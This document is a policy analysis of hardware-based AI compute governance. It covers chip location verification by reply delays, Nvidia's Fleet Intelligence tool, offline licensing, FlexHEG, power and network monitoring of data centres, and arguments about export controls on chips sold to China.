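Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the developers who demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 used servers from Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on Google's computers. This suggests that landmarks could use existing data centres. Wccftech reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had privately demonstrated its own location technology.

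Accuracy depends mainly on how close the nearest landmark is. The June 2026 paper on topology certificates located a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, to within 79 km in an area with many landmarks. It located a V100, a much older Nvidia chip whose nearest landmark was farther away, to within 298 km. The paper's method is a weaker version of the delay check for rented chips. It recognises each chip by small physical differences instead of a secret key.

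CSET says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to distinguish Singapore from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait, or to confirm that a chip is in the building named on a licence. Near China's border, landmarks would have to be very close to the data centres they check.

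The published results contain much less about how often an honest owner's chip would fail, which matters at least as much as accuracy.

Researchers also disagree about timing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considered it highly feasible to track chips' locations by their reply times within two to four years. A year later, Avellar and Grunewald thought regulators could introduce this in about one year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) helps explain the optimism. The H100 already has secure functions that could sign the replies, so a software change might be enough. Hardware that strongly resists tampering would need more research.

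That resistance matters because smugglers have physical possession of the chips. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel point out that someone with physical access might be able to extract a chip's secret key, and a reply would then no longer prove that it came from that chip. They propose identifying chips by their physical characteristics instead, and in small tests they re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy. That accuracy may not hold for millions of chips of the same model, some of them ageing or running hot.

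Cost estimates vary, but all are small. Brass and Aarne's own summary of IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* put the cost of setting up and running a network of several dozen landmarks at less than $1 million over several years. Transformer reports a later IAPS-based estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Avellar and Grunewald give the same annual range, plus as much as $1 million to develop the chips' firmware.

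If three million covered chips were abroad, the highest of these figures would be about $4 per chip per year. But the estimates cover only firmware and landmarks. Investigating chips that fail the check could easily cost more, since an inspector may have to fly to another country to find out why a server stopped responding.

CSET concluded that location verification would be affordable but not trivially cheap, and that it would help by generating leads and raising smugglers' costs. It also warned that the method's serious shortcomings had received too little attention. CSET's endorsement is more cautious than what campaigners for the Chip Security Act usually offer, but it still supports combining the delay check with physical inspections.

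### Satellites, inspections and owners' declarations

Satellite positioning is another way to locate a chip. A GPS receiver calculates its own position from the signals of several satellites, often to within a few metres. The signals are too weak to receive reliably inside a data centre, so owners would need antennas on the roof. A nearby transmitter can also imitate the signals. The verifier has to trust a position calculated by the owner's equipment, whereas the delay method relies on the verifier's own time measurements. IAPS judged the delay method harder to fake than GPS, though less precise.

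Satellites could instead act as landmarks and exchange timed messages with chips, but this too would require antennas, and the scheme's operator would have to pay for satellite access.

Avellar and Grunewald compared several methods that regulators could introduce within about a year. The table adds satellite positioning, which they didn't rate.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Their rating |
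|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping and sales documents | Where a chip was meant to go | Forged or incomplete records | Low |
| Video inspection | Which chips seem to be in a room | Staged or AI-generated pictures | Medium |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in a room and whether they work | High cost, staged equipment | High |
| Random return requests | Whether an owner can produce a chip quickly | Swapped labels | High |
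| Delay check | That a chip is near a landmark when it answers | Chips that are offline | High |
| Satellite positioning | Exact position | Weak indoor signals, imitation | Not rated |

The cheapest check is to have chip owners declare where their chips are. This is reasonable for a large American company that would lose a great deal by lying, but it does little to stop a company founded to smuggle chips.

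Inspectors who visit in person can also be deceived. Prosecutors allege that the dummy servers in the Super Micro case carried copied labels and serial numbers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that the company submit its representatives' names and credentials beforehand, and that inspectors check these on arrival and test whether the machines work. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and have it sign a message, which a replica couldn't do.

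Video inspections avoid travel, but AI can now generate convincing footage of a data centre in real time. Inspectors can make faking harder by giving unexpected instructions, such as asking staff to open a particular server or hold up a code.

A less familiar method is the random return request. BIS would pick serial numbers at random from a register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a US embassy or similar office, which would check them and send them back. If a company had sold a tenth of its chips, a request for 20 would include at least one missing chip about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>). If it had sold only 1%, BIS would need to request about 300 chips for a 95% chance of including a missing one.

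Removing a chip from a server isn't a great burden, because data centres do it whenever one fails. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where operators replaced about 0.45% a year. CSET still considers returns by post less robust than the delay check. The two may disagree about how easily someone could put a missing chip's label on another chip. Embassy staff could largely prevent that by testing the chip's secret key, though they would need equipment and training.

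American authorities also already hide tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips that they think smugglers may divert, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters. These trackers follow the crates and don't use the chips' own functions. They can cover the journey, when the delay check can't work, but would be impractical as a permanent check on every chip.

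### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install to run data centres more efficiently by spotting overheating, faults and wasted power. It also told the press that the technology could indicate which country a chip was in. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) notes that Nvidia wouldn't tell Reuters whether this could prevent smuggling. By November 2026, Nvidia was presenting the same product as a way to fight smuggling and diversion.

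The customer installs a small program, the agent, on each server. The agent reads information from the server and its chips and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. According to Nvidia, the agent can't change any settings, and anyone can inspect its source code. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Nvidia therefore couldn't switch chips off, even if it found through the service that they were in China.

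At its general release in 2026, Fleet Intelligence supported three generations of data-centre chips: Hopper, Blackwell and Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin. Only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips supported attestation, in which a chip uses its built-in key to sign evidence of its identity and firmware. The tool could therefore list a Hopper chip such as an H100 or H200 but could not confirm cryptographically that it was genuine. Most of the smuggling cases that American prosecutors have brought involve H100s or H200s. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes record that a later version added support for the older A100 and two models from the Ada Lovelace generation.

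The agent collects far more than a location check would need:

- how busy the chips are, how much memory and power they use, and how hot they get
- errors, and the state of the connections between chips
- the machine's processors, operating system, drivers and firmware
- signed integrity evidence, on chips that support it.

By default, the agent sends health data every minute, updates the inventory every hour and runs the signed check once a day, according to Nvidia's *Configuration* page. The service keeps data for 365 days unless the customer chooses another period. Customers see their own machines on a dashboard. Nvidia hosts the data and collects anonymous fault data from all users. A cloud company can set alerts on machines it rents out, but it and its tenant can't see each other's rules for sending alerts. BIS has no dashboard of its own. When BIS audits a customer, the customer uses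 the tool to verify its chips.

The *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* for an early version of Nvidia's software describes operators sorting their machines into "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country, so the location was only what the operator declared. Since version 1.4.1, the software agent has assigned the zones automatically, but the release notes don't explain how. Avellar and Grunewald report that Nvidia was developing a method based on reply times from its own servers, to appear first on Blackwell chips. This would be a real check on a chip's location if Nvidia calculates a strict maximum distance and doesn't just estimate the likely country.

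Customers can also request an inventory report digitally signed by Nvidia. The signature shows auditors that nobody has altered the report since Nvidia issued it, but the location in the report is only as reliable as the data Nvidia received.

The other obvious gap is that operators control what the agent reports. They can turn off the inventory, the signed check or individual types of data, or leave the agent off some servers. Those choices make sense in a maintenance tool, but to use the agent against smuggling, Nvidia would have to require certain settings and compare the list of reporting chips with its sales records. Its new requirement for non-American neoclouds could do this, but according to Voltgrid News, Nvidia has given no start date.

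The 100,000 chips now in the system are less than 2% of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, notes that the requirement will affect Nvidia's business partners in Malaysia and Singapore. Officials worry most about diversion in those countries, so the requirement could be useful well before it covers most chips. Nvidia also says it will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

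### What a signed reply adds to the security risk

The security risk of a location check comes from the parts that the chip doesn't already have. Nvidia's recent chips already contain secret keys for signing messages, because some customers want proof that a cloud company has given them a genuine, unaltered chip. A location check can use such a key to sign a random number, which doesn't require a new secret that could unlock or disable anything. A thief who extracted a chip's key could impersonate that chip with or without a location check.

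The new part is the program that responds to the landmark. It can be very small, since it only has to receive a fixed-length number, return a signature and reject any other input. Avellar and Grunewald recommend limiting its connection to the rest of the chip so that a flaw in the program would do less damage.

A shut-off requires more than a location check, because the chip has to obey a message from outside. Even if its programmers made no mistakes, anyone who obtained the authority to send that message could disable working chips. An attacker who took over a landmark used in a location check could falsify the results, and a smuggled chip might appear to be in Malaysia. This would embarrass the regulator and mislead investigators, but it wouldn't interrupt the customer's work.

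A register of chips' locations and users would be a more attractive target, because it could help a spy or saboteur choose which data centres to attack. Regulators could reduce the damage by storing only approximate locations and keeping buyers' names separately. CSET recommends that a BIS-certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. Otherwise, Nvidia would be checking its own customers and could lose sales if they failed.

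Both functions carry a risk from firmware updates. Adding a location check to chips already in use would require an update, and a criminal who could issue false updates could do almost anything to a chip that installed them. But Nvidia already updates its firmware, so the check would use an existing update route. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expressed doubt that the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware was secure enough. If it isn't, an owner might be able to remove the check by reinstalling an earlier version.

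A location check alone would reveal little compared with Fleet Intelligence. The Center for AI Safety argues that it would confirm only a chip's approximate region, not what models or data the chip was processing. Fleet Intelligence doesn't send the models either, but it records how busy the chips are and how much power they use, which could show when a company was running a large training job. Nvidia can reply that customers get something useful in return and can see and limit what the agent sends. That is a reasonable defence of Fleet Intelligence, but it makes it hard to argue that a chip's signed reply to a random number is an unacceptable danger in itself.

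The more serious concern is that regulators may later impose a penalty when a chip fails the check. Brass and Aarne themselves suggested in their 2024 paper that regulators might one day remotely lock down chips in restricted locations, once the necessary functions existed. The delay check could help regulators decide which chips to lock, but the manufacturer would have to add separate firmware to do it.

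## What compute governance needs from a chipmaker

A location check requires little from Nvidia beyond a key in each chip and a firmware update. Other proposals would limit how long a chip can run, how many chips can work together or what they can train, and these depend much more on the chipmaker.

### What only the maker can do

Nvidia is best placed to start a record of who holds which chips, because it knows what it made and who bought it first. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Center for a New American Security, 2024) argues that controls built into chips would also need a way to track the chips' owners. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that public information links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to a named company. Another 1.1 million are in China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to a mixture of smaller companies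 and unknown owners. Nvidia's sales records could presumably help identify more of these owners, except where chips have been resold privately.

The chipmaker also issues the keys that chips use for remote attestation. Nvidia fuses the H100's keys into the silicon during manufacture. A signature from one of these keys proves little unless Nvidia confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

Firmware gives Nvidia even more control. Its recent data-centre chips run only firmware that carries a valid cryptographic signature. An outside engineer could write firmware that limits a chip's operations, but couldn't install it without Nvidia's help. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) warns that someone with physical access to a chip can sometimes bypass this protection.

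Nvidia would also have to secure any built-in function that showed what a chip was doing against tampering. Some of the hardware for this already exists. The H100 counts its operations, memory accesses and traffic with other chips, and each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small processors that Nvidia could reprogram to check those counts. But Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and a dishonest owner might be able to alter the readings.

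### Offline licensing

CNAS proposed in 2024 that an AI chip should need an operating licence, a digital key that the maker or a regulator renews periodically. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described a similar scheme that year in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* and named it offline licensing. A typical design works like this:

1. The chip holds an allowance of time or operations, which runs down as it works.
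2. Before the allowance runs out, the chip generates a random number, and the owner sends it to the regulator.
3. The regulator signs a licence for that number.
4. The owner loads the licence. The chip checks the signature and restores the allowance.

The owner can carry the licence to the chip, so the chip never has to connect to the internet. In the RAND version, a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At that rate, a smuggler's 10,000 unlicensed chips would soon have only as much computing power as 100 licensed ones.

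Nvidia could probably build a basic version using functions its chips already have. CNAS thought that firmware updates could bring early licences to exported chips in the short term. A version that could resist tampering by a well-equipped owner would need new hardware. James Petrie, a researcher on hardware guarantees, has designed a version with 10,000 small security circuits spread across the chip, each controlling a piece of essential logic. At 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would use 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%.

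CNAS estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to make hardware governance mechanisms secure. It could take another four years for enough chips to have them. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated built-in off-switches as needing research and development.

The power to refuse a renewal is a kill switch, as it is with the licences Representative Foster wants to require, so Nvidia's strongest objection applies. The danger differs slightly from that of a chip that obeys a shut-off message. Someone who stole the regulator's signing key could license smuggled chips, but couldn't use it to turn chips off. If an attacker stopped the regulator from issuing licences, however, every chip could eventually use up its allowance and shut off.

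### Limits on linking chips

Running a leading model takes far fewer chips than training it, so the RAND report also proposed a "Fixed Set", in which a chip could communicate at full speed only with a group of chips approved in advance. BIS once asked for comments on limiting communication outside such a group to 1 gigabyte a second.

A model with 70 billion parameters produces about 140 gigabytes of updates in each training step, if each update takes two bytes. Sending them takes about 0.16 seconds at the 900 gigabytes a second commonly reported for the H100's fastest links. At 1 gigabyte a second, it takes 140 seconds, which would make ordinary training too slow to be practical.

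But developers are learning to train with less communication. If the chips exchanged updates only once every 500 steps, the 140 seconds would average under 0.3 seconds a step. Startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends pursuing offline licensing and the Fixed Set as nearer-term measures, but says limits on linking are unlikely to remain useful for long.

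Nvidia's chips already have fast links within a group, but nothing that enforces a low speed limit on connections outside it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the chip-level version of this limit as speculative, its lowest category. This seems the main proposal least worth a long fight with Nvidia, because it might be obsolete before it is ready.

### Checking training runs under an international agreement

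If two governments agreed to limit the computing power used to train any one model, each would want proof that the other was complying. One approach uses firmware to save regular snapshots of the model during training. Inspectors then rerun a segment of the training on computers that both sides trust and check whether the result matches. Researchers are still working out how to stop a developer from faking the records.

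Nvidia's confidential computing, which keeps data secret even from the machine's operator, could supply part of the evidence. The processors can sign a record of the software and data that a developer loads. When Petrie and Aarne reviewed it in 2025, the early version worked only within a single server, whereas the largest training runs involve thousands. Nvidia has suggested that later chips will support larger groups. It didn't claim that the early version could resist sophisticated physical tampering.

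*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more ambitious system, FlexHEG. It would put each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, simpler processor that monitors the data and instructions going in and out. This "guarantee processor" could sign a statement that a training run stayed below an agreed limit without revealing the model or the exact amount of computation. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the system would erase its keys and could permanently disable the chip.

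The processor could also enforce rules that the governments involved could update. In one arrangement, a chip would stop working unless it received new firmware about every three months. This would turn FlexHEG from a way of checking promises into another form of licensing, with the same danger that chips could be shut off remotely.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to build FlexHEG into their designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop mattering for the most advanced AI. If Nvidia began in January 2027, older chips would stop mattering between late 2030 and late 2034. The researchers wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, but FlexHEG built into chip designs would have missed that date even if Nvidia had started when they published.

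A quicker version would replace the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Amazon already fits its own cards in some Nvidia systems, so a cloud company might be able to do this without Nvidia's help. But an owner could disconnect a separate card more easily than a processor inside the chip.

### What Nvidia's refusal closes off

Nvidia's opposition to kill switches rules out offline licensing for now. Only Nvidia can secure its chips' firmware and turn their internal counters into reliable meters, so without its cooperation, compute governance loses the most precise evidence of what the chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that checks inside a chip can show its code and data directly, while outside observers have to infer what it is doing.

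They also doubt that anyone should rely on such checks yet. Researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading hardware companies. Firmware updates can't repair every hardware flaw, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would also have little reason to trust evidence from a chip designed by an American company, just as the United States would distrust a Huawei chip.

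Nvidia's refusal therefore matters most for export controls, where only the American government has to be convinced. An agreement with China would need methods that don't depend on trusting Nvidia, even if the company cooperated.

### Inspections, sensors and cloud records

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have inspectors in large data centres compare operators' declarations with measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If these methods couldn't show compliance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. This would require access to the building and its power supply, but no special function in the chips.

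Experiments with power sensors are promising. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, attached a current sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the chip doing permitted work. A program that learned only from those recordings then flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained forbidden training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data centre with sensors on 10,000 chips would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need to combine the readings or look for stronger evidence. The method can also fail if the original recordings are incomplete or the operator corrupts them.

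A meter on a whole data centre would be easier to install. In the simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham could detect nearly all large training runs that operators didn't try to hide, and most of those they did. They found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that power readings alone only weakly limit how much computing an operator can hide, but that rerunning the declared work tightens this limit considerably.

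Network monitoring could provide separate evidence. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose splitting the light in every optical cable that enters or leaves a data centre, so that a device can store short digital fingerprints of the data. An auditor could later demand the original data and check that it matches the fingerprints. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

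Cloud companies could report much of what regulators want to know without any new equipment. They already record who rents which chips, how many and for how long, so that they can bill customers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required reports on very large training runs and clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Reporting by cloud companies misses companies that own their chips, and a customer can split a job among several providers so that none sees all of it. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies could help fill those gaps.

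None of these methods can inspect a data centre that nobody has found. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how detection gets harder as the site gets smaller:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Outside signs | Chance of detection if nobody hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Good, mainly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, like those of a hospital or hotel | Much lower |
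| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units | Very low |

Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if its owner actively hides it. The threshold of about 10,000 comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may do better than researchers using public satellite images.

### Legal mandates and other companies

The US government doesn't need Nvidia's consent to require hardware security features. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal, suggests making them a condition of export licences, in stages, since some would take years to develop. BIS has already made laboratory tests a condition of selling the H200 to China. It could also require a new security feature for sales to other countries, if Nvidia had time to build one.

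A mandate can make Nvidia include a function, but it is harder to make the company build it well. Nvidia designed several chips to fall just within earlier export limits, and it could meet a security requirement with the weakest design that passed. CNAS suggested public prizes for finding flaws in existing chips and easier export terms for chips with better security. It also proposed that the Commerce Department promise chipmakers access to particular foreign markets if they developed the features, which might persuade Nvidia more than arguments about AI safety.

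Other chipmakers could adopt hardware governance before Nvidia does. AMD and Intel chips already have many of the necessary features, and Google remotely checks that the chips in its data centres haven't been compromised. A secure AMD chip would weaken the claim that hardware governance is impractical, though it wouldn't reveal anything about an Nvidia chip. If the feature remained optional for chipmakers, buyers who disliked it could choose Nvidia.

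Nvidia's suppliers may be more useful for keeping a register of chips. TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors, and only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory in quantity for the leading chips. Governments with access to these suppliers' production records could count new AI chips before Nvidia sold them, but would still need someone to report each later sale.

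### Objections to governing AI through chips

The most serious objection is that a government able to refuse licences could shut down another country's AI industry during an unrelated dispute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* predicts that many states would find this unacceptable. Supporters answer that several governments could share control. That protects a chip's owner only if the chip runs by default and several governments must agree to stop it. If the chip needs every government's approval to keep running, any one of them could shut it down.

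Baker and colleagues describe a milder alternative, in which a country could issue licences for its own chips using a few machines that the other side watches. The other side would learn how many licences the country issued but couldn't refuse any. Systems that only check compliance avoid the problem more completely, but governments would then need another way to punish violations.

Monitoring chips raises surveillance concerns even without a shut-off. Records of chips and what they are used for could expose trade secrets or military projects, and a sensor attached to a server could contain spying equipment. Researchers propose limiting monitoring to projects that use thousands of chips for months, publishing the designs of the monitoring devices, and letting both sides inspect them. A guarantee processor could also give a yes-or-no answer instead of sending the underlying data abroad.

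Petrie and colleagues add that a determined state can already carry out comprehensive surveillance. This is a weak defence, because a cheap system built into every chip would make surveillance much easier. They argue more convincingly that governments alarmed enough to want such an agreement would probably impose some oversight anyway, and could choose a more intrusive form.

The other main objection, as with required tracking, is that controls will push buyers towards chips without them. CNAS similarly feared that broad export controls would drive American companies out of supply chains. It argued that controls built into chips could reduce the problem by letting the government approve more sales. That works only if buyers prefer a monitored Nvidia chip to an unmonitored Chinese one, as most probably do for now.

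Falling costs may be harder to deal with. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how cheaper AI steadily increases the number of people and organisations with a reason to acquire a dangerous capability. If a model takes 100,000 H100s to train today and the requirement halves every year, it would take 6,250 after four years, too few for satellites to find reliably. Petrie and colleagues accept that FlexHEG could govern only the most demanding AI development. For its supporters, the benefit would be time to prepare before the same abilities spread.

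### Whether sales to China weaken the American hold on supply

These schemes rely on the concentrated supply of advanced chips. Licensed H200 sales do little to reduce that concentration, because they don't give China the lithography machines or memory factories it lacks.

Sales put more chips beyond American control. The 879,868 chips that BIS approved would fill 88 data centres of 10,000 each, about the smallest size that outsiders can usually detect. Nvidia had sold at most about 122,000 H200s under these licences by late October 2026, enough for 12 such data centres. The licences don't require the chips to have any function that would let the US government limit or check their later use. On Petrie and Aarne's estimate, H200s should lose most of their value for training the most advanced models before 2030, though owners could still use them to run models or train smaller ones.

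A licensed sale at least leaves a record of the chip and its first buyer, which smuggling may not. If legal sales replaced smuggling, they could make a future register more complete. But Chinese companies want more computing power than they can get, so many would probably buy both legal and smuggled chips.

The larger loss may be the missed chance to strike the bargain that CNAS suggested. When Trump approved the H200, he asked Nvidia for money instead of better security features. Beijing might well have rejected chips with new American controls, given its suspicions about the H20, but the US government could have asked Nvidia to develop those controls for chips sold elsewhere.

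That bargain will be worth less if Huawei's output grows as much by 2030 as in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario. Estimates from CNAS and from Petrie and Aarne suggest that controls inside American chips wouldn't be widespread until sometime between late 2030 and early 2035, even if Nvidia started work in January 2027. By then, an agreement covering only American chips could leave out a large part of China's computing power.
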